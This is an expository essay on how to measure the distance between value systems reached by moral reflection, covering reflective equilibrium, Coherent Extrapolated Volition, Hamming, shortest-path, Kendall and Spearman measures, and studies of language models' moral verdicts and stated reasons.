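# Measuring how far apart two reflected value systems are

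## What is being compared, and what a distance must do

Moral reflection is the practice of examining and revising one's own values. A person notices that two of her convictions conflict, or meets an argument that is new to her, and changes her mind. Philosophers treat this as a method for arriving at views worth holding. Since the early 2000s, some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that a very powerful AI system should act on what people would want after reflection, which may differ a good deal from what they want today.

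Both uses require a way to measure how close two value systems are. If two reflections start from nearly the same values, whether they also end with nearly the same values depends on what "nearly" means. Someone who cares about conduct will compare the decisions each system leads to, while someone who cares about reasons will compare how each system ranks things, and they may reach different answers about the same pair.

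### Reflection runs and endpoints

A reflection run is one pass of a reflective procedure, from some starting values to a stopping point. The endpoint is the value system the reasoner holds when the run stops. The reasoner may be a person, a formal model or a language model.

The procedure philosophers discuss most is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls named in 1971. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, a person begins with considered judgments, which are moral judgments she makes while reasonably well informed, calm, and with nothing to gain or lose. She looks for general principles that fit and explain these judgments, giving up a principle or a judgment where they clash, until the two agree. In the narrow version, she only smooths out irregularities in what she already thought. In the wide version, she considers every plausible principle,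 the arguments for and against each, and background theories from outside ethics. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever complete the wide version. So an actual run ends wherever the person stops, and two people's endpoints may differ partly because one stopped sooner.

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns this description into rules a computer can follow. A topic is a fixed pool of sentences, with their negations and the valid arguments that connect them. The agent has commitments (the sentences she accepts) and a theory (a set of principles from the same pool). She picks the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given her theory, and repeats. A theory scores higher for fitting the commitments and for implying much from few principles, and commitments score higher for staying faithful to the initial ones.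 The run stops when neither step changes anything, which always happens eventually because the pool allows only finitely many states and the score never falls.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives a small example of such a run. An agent starts with three verdicts: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages; a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five; a bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five. One available principle is that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing one. It implies the first and third verdicts but contradicts the second. With Freivogel's weights, the agent adopts the principle and reverses her second verdict. From the same starting point, she could have resolved the conflict differently, for instance by choosing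 another theory, and ended with different values.

Language models can go through something similar. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), for example, links reflective equilibrium to algorithms that run on large language models. In a looser sense, a debate between two models is also a run, since each may revise its position. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) studied such debates about who was to blame in a moral case. It tracked the models' verdicts separately from the values they invoked, using another model to identify up to five values in each explanation. In those debates, models that came to agree on blame also came to invoke more similar values, but agreement in verdicts does not guarantee agreement in reasons.

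### Where the question comes from

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) shows the practical stake most plainly. It proposes that a superintelligent system should first work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up farther together, and then act where those extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky allowed that extrapolation could have more than one outcome. His example is Fred, a hunter-gatherer who would need years of education before he could specify the design of an AI. Yudkowsky expected different versions of Fred, alike at the start and separated only by quantum chance, to "probably write different AIs".

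He introduced three quantities for such cases and called them ad hoc. Spread describes an extrapolated wish that is unpredictable, intractable to compute, or random, so that several outcomes are probable. Muddle measures self-contradiction, as when a person would reject a banana if given one and complain if not. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person's present self. At short distance, she would readily agree after an explanation. At medium distance, she would need long education and argument, and at long distance she would find the wish incomprehensible.

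Yudkowsky's "distance" is between a person today and her own reflected self, not between two reflected selves. His notion of "spread" is closer to the latter, but it means only that there are several outcomes. Fred's reflected selves in two possible futures might disagree about bananas or about murder, and both cases count as spread. Telling these cases apart requires a measure of how far the outcomes are from each other, which he did not supply.

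Yudkowsky's proposal can tolerate some sensitivity to small differences at the start, but it fails if nearly everything is that sensitive. Where the course of humankind is unpredictable, he wanted the system to leave options open and wait. He allowed that different acceptable ways of defining the extrapolation might settle into different stable results or might all reach "essentially the same endpoint", and he was content with either so long as people ended up somewhere good. He wrote that a bird chirping at the programmers' window could change the outcome, since "small things have large effects". Yet he conceded that enough spread would defeat the plan, because there would no longer be anything that humanity could be said to want. How much spread is too much depends on how far endpoints can differ and still count as "essentially the same".

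A later statement of the idea has the same gap. Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* limits the system to whatever most existing humans, once extrapolated, would predictably want in common. Two people may both want children to be safe but disagree about how much freedom to trade for that safety. Whether they want the same thing depends on how specifically their wants are described.

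According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls acknowledged that even one person may have no unique reflective equilibrium, and that the course of reflection may affect which principles she settles on. There is some evidence for this. In an experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), cited in the same entry, the order and framing of cases swayed professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Critics have since asked whether a method with several possible results can justify any of them. Freivogel asks whether agents with different starting points reach the same output, or outputs that are "sufficiently similar", and answering that requires a measure of similarity. Researchers have begun to study this with simulations. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) found it surprisingly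 hard for a community of simulated agents to converge on a few equilibria.

### Three conditions on a distance

In mathematics, a metric is a distance that meets three conditions. The distance from x to y, written d(x, y), is never negative.

- Identity: d(x, y) = 0 exactly when x and y are the same thing. Two points on a map with no gap between them are one point.
- Symmetry: d(x, y) = d(y, x). In a straight line, Bern is as far from Zurich as Zurich is from Bern.
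- The triangle inequality: d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). Going from Bern to Zurich by way of Basel cannot be shorter than going straight there.

A comparison of value systems can easily fail these modest demands. For example, there is no reason to expect Yudkowsky's distance to be symmetric. An adult usually understands what she wanted at six, but at six she would not have understood many of her adult wishes, so the difficulty of explaining depends on who is explaining to whom. Such a measure may still be worth having, but anyone who reports it has to give its direction, because the distance from one endpoint to the other may differ from the distance back.

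The triangle inequality reduces the number of comparisons a researcher has to make. Suppose she compares a hundred endpoints with one reference endpoint and finds each within a distance r of it. If the inequality holds, she knows that any two of the hundred lie within 2r of each other without comparing all 4,950 pairs. If it fails, she can infer nothing about the pairs from the hundred comparisons.

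Identity is the condition that measures of values most often fail to meet, usually by design. A pseudometric keeps symmetry and the triangle inequality but allows different things to be at distance zero. For example, if we compare people by the difference in their heights, two different people of equal height are at distance zero. The same happens whenever we measure the distance between endpoints by comparing some feature of them. A utilitarian and a Kantian who answered every question on a list alike would be at distance zero by that list. Whether that is a defect depends on whether their reasons matter for the purpose at hand. We can always restore the identity condition by treating everything at distance zero as a single thing, but then we are comparing classes of value systems that match on the chosen feature, rather than the value systems themselves.

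### Scales, thresholds and starting points

Three disagreements on a list of four questions are a much larger difference than three on a list of twenty, so researchers commonly normalise raw distances by dividing them by the largest possible value. This puts every distance between 0 and 1, and the two distances here become 0.75 and 0.15. Dividing by a fixed number preserves all three conditions, but dividing by a number that changes from pair to pair may not. Suppose we divide the number of disagreements by the number of questions both parties answered. Let x answer yes to questions 1 and 2, y answer yes to questions 2 and 3, and z answer no to question 1 and yes to question 3, with each leaving the remaining question open. Then x and y agree on the only question they both answered, as do y and z, but x and z disagree on theirs. The distance from x to z is therefore 1, while the distances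 from x to y and from y to z are both 0, which violates the triangle inequality. Unanswered questions are common, since the agents in Beisbart and colleagues' model need not take a stance on every sentence, and neither do people.

Normalising also does not guarantee that equal values on different scales represent equal differences. A value of 0.2 on a scale of verdicts and a value of 0.2 on a scale of rankings are both a fifth of the maximum, but the two maxima are different things.

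A distance measures how far apart two endpoints are, whereas a test of sameness gives only a yes or no, for instance on whether the two can be held together without contradiction. One can turn a distance into a test by choosing a threshold and calling two endpoints close if they lie within it. This loses information, and it allows x to be close to y, and y to z, when x and z are not close. A chain of small steps can therefore join value systems that hardly anyone would call alike. One can also turn strict identity into a distance by assigning 0 to identical endpoints and 1 to all others. This distance satisfies all three conditions but is nearly useless, because it assigns the same value to a trivial difference and a total one.

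The claim that small differences at the start do not decide the result involves two distances, one between the starting values s₁ and s₂ and one between the endpoints e₁ and e₂. A natural way to state the claim is that d(e₁, e₂) ≤ K · d(s₁, s₂) for every pair of runs, with some modest number K. If K is below 1, reflection draws people together. If the smallest workable K is 50, some slight initial difference has grown fiftyfold. The measure has to apply to both starting values and endpoints, and starting values are often too disorderly for a measure that assumes, say, a clean ranking. Runs can also diverge from identical values. Freivogel notes that the formal model breaks some ties at random, so one starting point may lead to several endpoints. No K satisfies the inequality in that case, because the starting distance is zero. The distance among such reruns sets a noise floor, and a difference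 between endpoints that falls below it is not evidence of a difference in starting values.

### Five views of closeness

None of this settles what d should measure. There are at least five defensible answers.

1. Two endpoints are close when they give the same verdicts on a set of probe dilemmas, moral cases put to each endpoint in order to read off what it decides.
2. Closeness is a matter of priorities, so what counts is whether the endpoints agree on which value gives way to which.
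3. One can ask each reasoner to write down her values, and call the endpoints close when the written statements are similar.
4. Endpoints are close when the holder of each would judge the other's conclusions right, or at least acceptable.
5. What matters is the cost of a mix-up: two endpoints are close when little is lost, by the standards of either, if someone acts on the other instead.

Acceptance and loss are directional. A tolerant person may accept a strict person's conclusions even if the strict person does not accept theirs, so symmetry cannot be assumed for either.

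### Three endpoints and eight dilemmas

An invented example shows exactly what each of these views implies. Suppose three reflection runs begin from almost the same values and stop at endpoints A, B and C. Each endpoint is a ranking of the same five values, from the one that gives way last to the one that gives way first.

| Endpoint | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | welfare | honesty | fairness | liberty | loyalty |
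| B | honesty | welfare | fairness | liberty | loyalty |
| C | welfare | honesty | fairness | loyalty | liberty |

B is A with the top two values exchanged, and C is A with the bottom two exchanged.

Each of the eight probe dilemmas sets one value against another. Four set welfare against honesty, as when a nurse could spare a dying patient distress by lying. Two set fairness against liberty, as when a village can share scarce water equally only by taking control of private wells. One sets honesty against fairness, because answering one candidate's question truthfully would give her an advantage over the others. In the last, which sets liberty against loyalty, a daughter wants to leave a family business that depends on her. In each dilemma, an endpoint decides in favor of the value it ranks higher.

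| Dilemmas | Values in conflict | A decides for | B decides for | C decides for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | welfare, honesty | welfare | honesty | welfare |
| 5–6 | fairness, liberty | fairness | fairness | fairness |
| 7 | honesty, fairness | honesty | honesty | honesty |
| 8 | liberty, loyalty | liberty | liberty | loyalty |

Five values form ten pairs, but the eight dilemmas cover only four of those pairs, and half of the dilemmas concern the same one. Someone who collected cases from hospital practice could easily end up with a list like this, but would probably get a different one from family disputes.

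## First view: endpoints are close when they give the same verdicts

The main argument for comparing endpoints by their verdicts is that other people mostly encounter a person's values through what those values lead her to do. Suppose a hospital must choose between two advisers on what its nurses may tell dying patients. If both would give the same advice about every patient, the choice makes no patient better or worse off, whatever each adviser believes about the foundations of ethics. Yudkowsky's proposal has a similar emphasis, since it requires people's extrapolated wishes to agree on what should happen, but not on why.

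Verdicts are also easy to compare. A Kantian talks about duties and a utilitarian about welfare, but both can say whether the nurse may lie. So can a language model, or a formal agent whose whole theory is a few sentences. A researcher can compare their answers without deciding which theory is right, or even describing the theories. This probably helps explain why the approach is so common. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the moral competence of language models, and all but one evaluated the models' verdicts on cases.

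A list of verdicts on imagined cases shows what an endpoint prescribes, but not whether its holder follows the prescription. Snoswell and colleagues point out that how well a language model understands moral concepts does not predict whether it behaves accordingly. People can also fail to act on their moral understanding.

### Counting disagreements

To compare two endpoints, we put the same n probe dilemmas to each and write down the verdicts as two lists, v and w. The normalised Hamming distance is the share of dilemmas on which the lists differ:

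d(v, w) = (number of dilemmas on which v and w differ) / n

Richard Hamming devised the count in 1950 to find errors in strings of digits. It is a metric on lists of verdicts. Two lists at distance 0 are identical, and the distance from v to w equals the distance from w to v. The triangle inequality holds because wherever v and w differ, any third list must differ from at least one of them.

For the three invented endpoints and the eight dilemmas, the distances are as follows.

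| Pair | Dilemmas on which they differ | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1–4 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| A and C | 8 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| B and C | 1–4 and 8 | 5/8 = 0.625 |

On this list, B is four times as far from A as C is.

Applied to endpoints rather than lists, the measure is only a pseudometric, because two different endpoints can be at distance 0. Suppose a fourth endpoint, D, ranks honesty first, then fairness, liberty, loyalty and finally welfare. D gives the same eight verdicts as B, because the only dilemmas that involve welfare set it against honesty, which both endpoints rank higher. The distance between them is therefore 0. But B ranks welfare second and D ranks it last, so they would disagree about what a man should do if he must choose between standing by his brother and preventing harm to a stranger.

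The count also treats every difference as equally large. If the possible answers are that the nurse must lie, may lie or must not lie, then "must" is as far from "may" as it is from "must not". One could count neighbouring answers as half a disagreement. Researchers who simulate reflection use a variant with a third value for questions an agent leaves open. Both options require someone to decide how much each kind of difference matters.

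### Which dilemmas go on the list

B looks so far from A because half of the dilemmas set welfare against honesty, the only point on which A and B disagree. If a researcher instead drew her cases from family disputes, and ended up with one dilemma that set welfare against honesty, four that set liberty against loyalty, and the same three others, the order would reverse.

| List of dilemmas | A–B | A–C | B–C |
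|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 4/8 | 1/8 | 5/8 |
| Family disputes | 1/8 | 4/8 | 5/8 |
| One dilemma for each of the ten pairs of values | 1/10 | 1/10 | 2/10 |

The distance from A to B is the share of cases on the list in which welfare conflicts with honesty, and the distance from A to C is the share in which liberty conflicts with loyalty. Which distance is larger therefore depends on the choice of cases, not on the endpoints themselves.

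The choice of list can also decide whether reflection seems to move people apart or bring them closer. Suppose two reasoners start out disagreeing only about liberty and loyalty, and end up disagreeing only about welfare and honesty. Their distance grows from 1/8 to 4/8 on the original list but shrinks from 4/8 to 1/8 on the list of family disputes. The two researchers would therefore publish opposite conclusions about the same two reflection runs, even though both measured correctly.

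A definite use for the measure can determine the mix of dilemmas. If a hospital wants to know how often two advisers would disagree, the list should contain each kind of dilemma about as often as the hospital meets it. A distance of 0.5 then means that the advisers will disagree in about half of the cases. For a question about the values of humankind after reflection, there is no such caseload to determine the mix. Using one dilemma for each pair of values makes B and C equally far from A, but this choice is neutral only relative to a particular division into five values. Someone who split welfare into health and happiness would have more pairs and a different mix.

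Adding easy questions also changes the distances. If a researcher adds 92 questions on which everyone agrees, the distance from A to B falls from 0.5 to 0.04, although neither endpoint has changed. A small distance by itself is therefore little evidence that two endpoints are close. The added questions do not change which of two endpoints is nearer to a third. They also do not change the ratio of final to initial distance, provided that the starting values agree on them too.

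Large collections of cases do not solve the problem. Snoswell and colleagues found test sets that ranged from 8 vignettes in medical ethics to over 97,000 variants of the trolley problem. The larger set measures agreement about trolley problems much more precisely, but it does not measure agreement about family loyalty. Of the 69 papers, 54% used artificial dilemmas, 35% staged everyday scenarios, and only 20% used real cases (some used more than one kind). Two endpoints that agree on most artificial dilemmas may still disagree on the cases their holders will meet.

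In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) found that a new set of cases reversed how language models compared with laypeople at picking out morally relevant features. Six models worked through moral vignettes in stages, identifying the relevant features, weighing them, attaching reasons to them, reaching a conclusion and naming any missing information. Nearly 600 assessors compared the responses in pairs, with each other and with the best answers from a small group of laypeople. On twelve vignettes from published collections, no model did worse than the laypeople at any stage, and four did better at identifying the relevant features. The researchers then wrote twelve new vignettes that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. On these, no model did better than the laypeople at identifying the relevant features, and three did significantly worse. The assessors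 rated quality rather than counting matching verdicts, and the second experiment used different assessors. Still, someone who saw only the first set of cases would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the second.

### Disagreements that come as a package

Moral judgments are often connected, unlike Hamming's digits, where an error in one place implied nothing about the next. Suppose two members of a disciplinary panel agree that a doctor acted deliberately (p), but only one thinks that she did harm (q). They must then also disagree about whether she both acted deliberately and did harm (p and q). The Hamming count is 2, but both disagreements would disappear if either member changed their mind about the harm.

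Duddy and Piggins (2012), in *A measure of distance between judgment sets*, call this double counting and propose an alternative. They work in judgment aggregation, the study of how a group should combine its members' yes-or-no judgments on connected questions. Taking the majority view on each question can produce contradictory judgments. One remedy is to choose the consistent set of judgments with the smallest total distance from the members' own sets, so the choice depends on how distance is measured.

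Their measure starts from all the complete and consistent sets of judgments. For p, q and "p and q" there are four such sets, because the answers to p and q determine the answer to "p and q". We can name the sets by those first two answers: yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no.

1. One set lies between two others if it is distinct from both and agrees, on every question, with at least one of them. No-no lies between yes-no and no-yes: it rejects p as no-yes does, rejects q as yes-no does, and rejects "p and q" as they both do. Nothing lies between yes-yes and yes-no, because any such set would have to accept p, and these two are the only consistent sets that do.
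2. Draw a point for each set, and join two points with a line if no set lies between them. Here the lines form a square, running from yes-yes to yes-no to no-no to no-yes and back to yes-yes.
3. The distance between two sets is the number of lines on the shortest path from one to the other.

| Pair of judgment sets | Hamming count | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|
| yes-yes and yes-no | 2 | 1 |
| yes-yes and no-yes | 2 | 1 |
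| yes-no and no-no | 1 | 1 |
| no-yes and no-no | 1 | 1 |
| yes-no and no-yes | 2 | 2 |
| yes-yes and no-no | 3 | 2 |

The two panel members answer yes-yes and yes-no, so they are now at distance 1. People who disagree about both the deliberateness and the harm are at distance 2, whether or not they also disagree about the conjunction.

Duddy and Piggins derive the measure from five axioms. The first three are the conditions for a metric. The fourth requires that if some set lies between A and B, then d(A, B) = d(A, C) + d(C, B) for some set C different from both. The fifth requires that two different sets with nothing between them be at distance 1. The Hamming count satisfies the first four but violates the fifth, since it puts yes-yes and yes-no at distance 2. The rationale for the fifth is that when nothing lies between two sets, the judgments they share ensure that settling one disputed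 judgment settles the rest, so there is really only one thing in dispute.

They prove that shortest-path length is the only measure that satisfies all five axioms. Any such measure assigns length 1 to each line in the graph, so by the triangle inequality no distance can exceed the length of the shortest path. The fourth axiom lets us split a distance in two whenever something lies between its ends, and we can keep splitting until nothing lies between the ends of any piece. Each piece then has length 1, and together the pieces form a path, so the distance is also at least the length of the shortest path.

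The choice of measure can change which view counts as the best compromise. In an example from Duddy and Piggins, two people hold yes-yes, two hold yes-no and three hold no-yes. No-yes has the smallest total distance from the group by the Hamming count, with 8 against 10 for yes-yes. Yes-yes has the smallest total by the shortest path, with 5 against 6 for no-yes. If these were the endpoints of seven reflection runs, the most central one would reject p by the Hamming count and accept it by the shortest path.

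The measure also keeps the repeated hospital dilemmas in the invented example from inflating the distances. If every endpoint decides by a ranking of values, then dilemmas 1 to 4 always receive the same answer, and no consistent list of verdicts lies between A's and B's. The distance is 1 from A to B, 1 from A to C, and 2 from B to C.

That result depends on excluding endpoints that judge the four dilemmas separately. If we allow them, lists of verdicts appear between A's and B's, and the distance goes back up to 4. In the panel's case, logic alone connects the judgments, but someone can permit a lie to a dying patient and forbid one to a patient who will recover without contradiction. So a researcher who wants to correct for double counting among moral dilemmas first needs some moral theory to decide which verdicts belong together, and much of the appeal of comparing verdicts was that she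 could do without one.

It is also unclear whether she should always want the correction. Four questions that test the same conviction are redundant if the list is meant to sample someone's convictions. But if it is meant to sample occasions for acting, the questions represent four different patients, and an endpoint that permits the lie permits lying to all four. Similarly, someone who comes to believe that animal suffering matters may reverse a thousand verdicts through that one change of mind. The shortest path better measures how much two people would have to settle in order to agree, while the Hamming count better measures how differently they would act in the meantime. Since the argument for comparing verdicts was about conduct, the Hamming count seems the more natural choice here, as long as the list contains separate decisions and no logical consequences of decisions already on it.

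### Graded verdicts

Researchers often ask for a rating instead of a yes or no, for example from 1 (not wrong at all) to 7 (extremely wrong). The usual measures are then the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and the correlation r, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together in proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. These can disagree about who is close to whom. Suppose three endpoints rate four acts:

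- P = (2, 3, 4, 5)
- Q = (4, 5, 6, 7)
- R = (3, 4, 4, 3)

R is closer to P than Q is by Euclidean distance (about 2.45 versus 4), but Q is closer by correlation with P (1 versus 0).

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser explained in 1953 what is going on. They distinguished three features of a set of ratings. Elevation is the mean. Scatter is how widely the ratings spread around the mean, which we can calculate as the square root of the sum of the squared deviations. Shape is what remains once we set those two aside, namely the pattern of high and low ratings. Budescu (1980), in *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity*, notes that the correlation does not depend on elevation or scatter, while the Euclidean distance reflects all three and can be split into a term for each. With n ratings, means x̄ and ȳ, and scatters s and t, the split is

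d² = n(x̄ − ȳ)² + (s − t)² + 2st(1 − r)

The terms stand for elevation, scatter and shape, in that order.

| Pair | Elevation | Scatter | Shape | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| P and R | 0 | 1.53 | 4.47 | 6 |

Q judges every act two points more harshly than P does but ranks the acts in the same order, so they differ only in elevation. R is no harsher than P on average, but P considers the fourth act the worst, while R considers it no worse than the first.

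Which endpoint is closer to P depends on what the ratings are for. If we use them to set penalties, Q's harshness matters a lot. If we use them to choose the lesser of two wrongs, P and Q would always choose alike, and R would sometimes choose differently. Turning the ratings back into yes-or-no verdicts doesn't avoid the problem, because the answer then depends on the cutoff. If we call an act wrong only when its rating is above 4, P differs from Q on two acts and from R on one, but if we also count a rating of 4 as wrong, P differs from each of them on two acts.

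A high correlation between two endpoints may also show only that neither is bizarre. In *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads*, Carlier, Karch and colleagues (2024) started with 88 similarity measures, removed the duplicates and the unsuitable ones, and compared the remaining 43 on five sets of emotion ratings from couples and from people in different cultures. The raw correlations were high for almost every pair, whether or not the two people had anything particular in common, because nearly everyone rates pleasant emotions higher than unpleasant ones. Moral ratings probably follow the same pattern, since nearly everyone rates murder as worse than a broken lunch date. Carlier and colleagues advise against Pearson's correlation altogether, and they suggest subtracting each item's average rating before comparing when shared patterns threaten to dominate the result.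 The comparison is then between how two endpoints depart from the common view. This is usually a better comparison, although the result depends on whose ratings went into the average.

### The same verdicts for different reasons

All of these measures share a weakness, which is that they ignore people's reasons for their verdicts. Two people may both forbid the nurse's lie, one because patients who discover such lies stop trusting their nurses, and the other because the patient has a right to the truth. A measure that compares only verdicts would find no difference between them in this case.

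Philosophers can construct many pairs of theories that give the same verdicts for different reasons. Consequentialism says that the right act is the one with the best outcome. A consequentialist can still match the verdicts of a theory that forbids lying even to prevent several other people from lying, though the two views seem incompatible. She can treat "I tell a lie now" as part of an outcome and rank every outcome that contains it below every outcome that does not. She would then refuse to lie in exactly the same cases. Philosophers call this consequentialising a theory. Some think it works for almost any plausible moral theory, so the contrast between consequentialism and its rivals matters less than it seemed. Others object that it gets the explanation backwards, since the outcome ranks low because lying is wrong. If we measure distance by comparing verdicts, the original theory and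 its recast version are at distance 0 on every list of dilemmas.

There is some evidence that language models can reach similar verdicts for different reasons. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 vignettes in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can save only one of two groups. They scored verdicts and reasons separately. The verdict score was how often a model saved the larger group in the 320 vignettes where the groups differed in size. To score reasons, they had another model identify which of 16 rationales each explanation contained. Eight were consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and eight were deontological (based on duties or rules), such as treating everyone equally. The score for reasons runs from −1, when all the rationales are deontological, to +1, when all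 are consequentialist.

Two of the models, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3 32B, saved the larger group 94% and 95% of the time. They disagreed in at most about 11% of those cases, since they could only disagree when at least one of them didn't save the larger group. Their scores for reasons were 0.09 and −0.23, so one leaned slightly towards consequentialist rationales and the other more clearly towards deontological ones.

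This suggests that the two models reach the same verdicts for different reasons, but does not show it. The scores for reasons cover all 640 vignettes, including those with groups of equal size, on which the models may have disagreed more often. The scores are also averages, so they do not show which explanation went with which verdict. The classification of reasons is disputable too. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that "save the vulnerable" could express either a duty or a calculation of benefits. They also found that models that cited equality more often tended to save the larger group more often. That makes sense if a model treats every life as equal and then counts lives. The two rationales, though classified under opposing theories, would then be parts of one rule.

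The experiments by Kilov and colleagues are weak evidence for the same point. On the new vignettes, three models were worse than laypeople at identifying what mattered morally, but no model differed significantly from the laypeople in how well it combined its reasons into a conclusion. Answers can apparently differ in quality at an early stage without a detectable difference at the end. However, the assessors judged how well each conclusion drew the reasons together, not whether the conclusions were the same, and there may have been a difference that the experiments did not detect.

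Adding reasons to the comparison is difficult because the reasons a system states may not be the ones that determine its verdicts. When Samway and colleagues asked models to decide first and explain afterwards, instead of reasoning first, the average score for reasons rose from 0.05 to 0.23, and the share of cases in which models saved the larger group fell from 79% to 64%. Of the 69 papers surveyed by Snoswell and colleagues, 33 asked models to justify their verdicts, but none investigated whether the verdicts were based on those justifications.

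### Would the reasons ever change a verdict?

Someone who compares verdicts can reply that this objection applies only to short lists of cases. If two endpoints have different reasons, their verdicts will differ on some other case, and if their verdicts never differ, it is hard to see why the difference in reasons should matter. Snoswell and colleagues hold a similar view about justifications, which they think are valuable only insofar as they express considerations that the agent would treat as equally binding in similar cases.

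Adding further cases works well for ordinary examples. B and D gave the same eight verdicts, but they disagree on a further dilemma between welfare and loyalty. The two people who forbid the nurse's lie will probably disagree if we add that the patient has an hour to live and nobody could ever discover the lie. The person who was worried about trust now has little reason to object, while the person who believes in a right to the truth has as much reason as before. One could test Qwen 3 32B in the same way. If its appeals to equality govern what it does, replacing a doctor with a criminal should leave its verdict unchanged.

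But these examples also show that reasons help us find where verdicts diverge. We knew which detail to change because we knew the reasons. Without them, we would have to search blindly, which is hopeless because just 20 features that a case may have or lack give more than a million combinations. So even someone who cares only about verdicts should collect reasons as clues to where verdicts might diverge, then check those clues against further cases. If two endpoints agree on a hundred dilemmas but give different reasons, we can't yet conclude that they are close, because they may still disagree on other dilemmas.

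The consequentialised theories are harder to deal with, because their verdicts are identical in every case. A defender of the verdict view can insist that the two theories are the same for every practical purpose, and if both were final, I think most people who care about conduct would have to agree. But a run may stop before reflection is complete, and one more step could separate them. Suppose the run resumes and the consequentialist hears the argument that it is self-indulgent to rank a world lower merely because a lie in it is her own. If she accepts it, she will start telling lies that prevent other people's lies. Someone who refuses to lie because the person in front of her has a right to the truth never relied on that ranking, so the argument may not move her.

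## Second view: endpoints are close when they rank values alike

If reasons help us find the cases on which two endpoints disagree, we might compare the reasons themselves. One simple way is to compare the endpoints' priority orders, which show which value takes priority when two conflict.

A priority order is compact. A's ranking fits on one line, yet it settles every conflict between two of A's five values, including conflicts nobody has put to A. B and D gave identical verdicts on the eight dilemmas, but their rankings differ. A ranking also shows what a disagreement is about. Two hospital advisers who differ on forty cases in a hundred may not be able to tell from those cases what they should discuss, but they will know if they find out that one ranks welfare above honesty and the other does the reverse.

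These advantages depend on the verdicts following from a ranking. We stipulated that our invented endpoints follow rankings, but a person's or a language model's verdicts may not fit any. This view also fails to separate some pairs that have different reasons for their verdicts. For example, the consequentialist who ranks her own lies below everything else and the person who believes in a right to the truth both put honesty first.

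### Counting reversed pairs

The Kendall distance is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. With n values there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so dividing by that number puts the distance between 0 and 1. Spearman's correlation instead uses how far each value moves. If dᵢ is the difference between the positions of value i in the two rankings, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly opposite ones.

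| Pair | Pairs of values in opposite order | Kendall distance | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | welfare–honesty | 1/10 | 0.9 |
| A and C | liberty–loyalty | 1/10 | 0.9 |
| B and C | both of the above | 2/10 | 0.8 |
| B and D | welfare with fairness, liberty and loyalty | 3/10 | 0.4 |
| A and D | welfare with each of the others | 4/10 | 0 |

B and C are now equally far from A, although the eight dilemmas put B four times as far away. This is because the Kendall distance is the Hamming distance for a list with exactly one dilemma per pair of values, so it too depends on how someone has divided up the values. If we replace welfare in each ranking with health and happiness, side by side, A and B differ on two pairs while A and C still differ on one. *Generalized Distances between Rankings* (Kumar and Vassilvitskii, 2010) proves more generally that giving an item a weight of 2 has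 the same effect as replacing it with two items of weight 1. Anyone who draws up the list of values is therefore also setting their weights, even if unintentionally.

Spearman's correlation squares the moves, so it penalises one long move more than several short ones. D moves A's first value to last place, which reverses four pairs and gives a correlation of 0. An endpoint that swapped A's top two values and reversed the bottom three would also differ from A on four pairs, but the correlation would be 0.5. Someone who wants to know how many two-sided conflicts the endpoints decide differently should therefore prefer the Kendall distance. The Kendall distance is also a metric, whereas 1 − ρ is not. If welfare moves down A one place at a time, 1 − ρ gives a distance of 0.1 for each of the first two steps but 0.3 for both together, which is more than their sum. The square root of 1 − ρ is a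 metric.

### Agreement among many rankings

Kendall's W measures agreement among any number of rankings at once. We add up the positions that each value receives. If the rankings agree perfectly, the totals are as spread out as they can be, and if the rankings cancel each other out, the totals are equal. For m rankings of n values, with S the sum of the squared deviations of the totals from their mean,

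W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

and W runs from 0 to 1. For A, B and C the totals are 4, 5, 9, 13 and 14, so S is 82 and W is about 0.91. W is also a rescaled average: the mean Spearman correlation over all pairs of rankings equals (mW − 1)/(m − 1), here 0.87.

*Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025) used W to test whether language models share a priority order. The researchers first asked 11 models what it takes for an AI system to function optimally, and sorted the answers into six themes: Ethics and Responsibility, Social Good, Performance, Adaptive Capacity, Relational Integration (building trust and being easy to work with) and Agency. They then had 11 models, mostly from the same developers as the first 11, rank these themes 20 times each by importance to their own optimal functioning. Every model ranked Agency last every time, so they left it out of the analysis.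 For the other five themes, W was .717 across models. Within a single model's 20 runs, it ranged from .66 to .98, and was above .90 for eight of the 11 models.

A W of .717 among eleven rankings corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of about 0.69, which is substantial but well short of a common ranking. Leaving out Agency was right, because including it would have raised W to about 0.84 without any more agreement on the other five values, much as adding easy questions shrinks a Hamming distance. The remaining agreement was mostly that models ranked ethics, social good and performance above adaptability and relations. Differences within each of these two tiers were not significant, so only six of the ten pairs had a reliable order.

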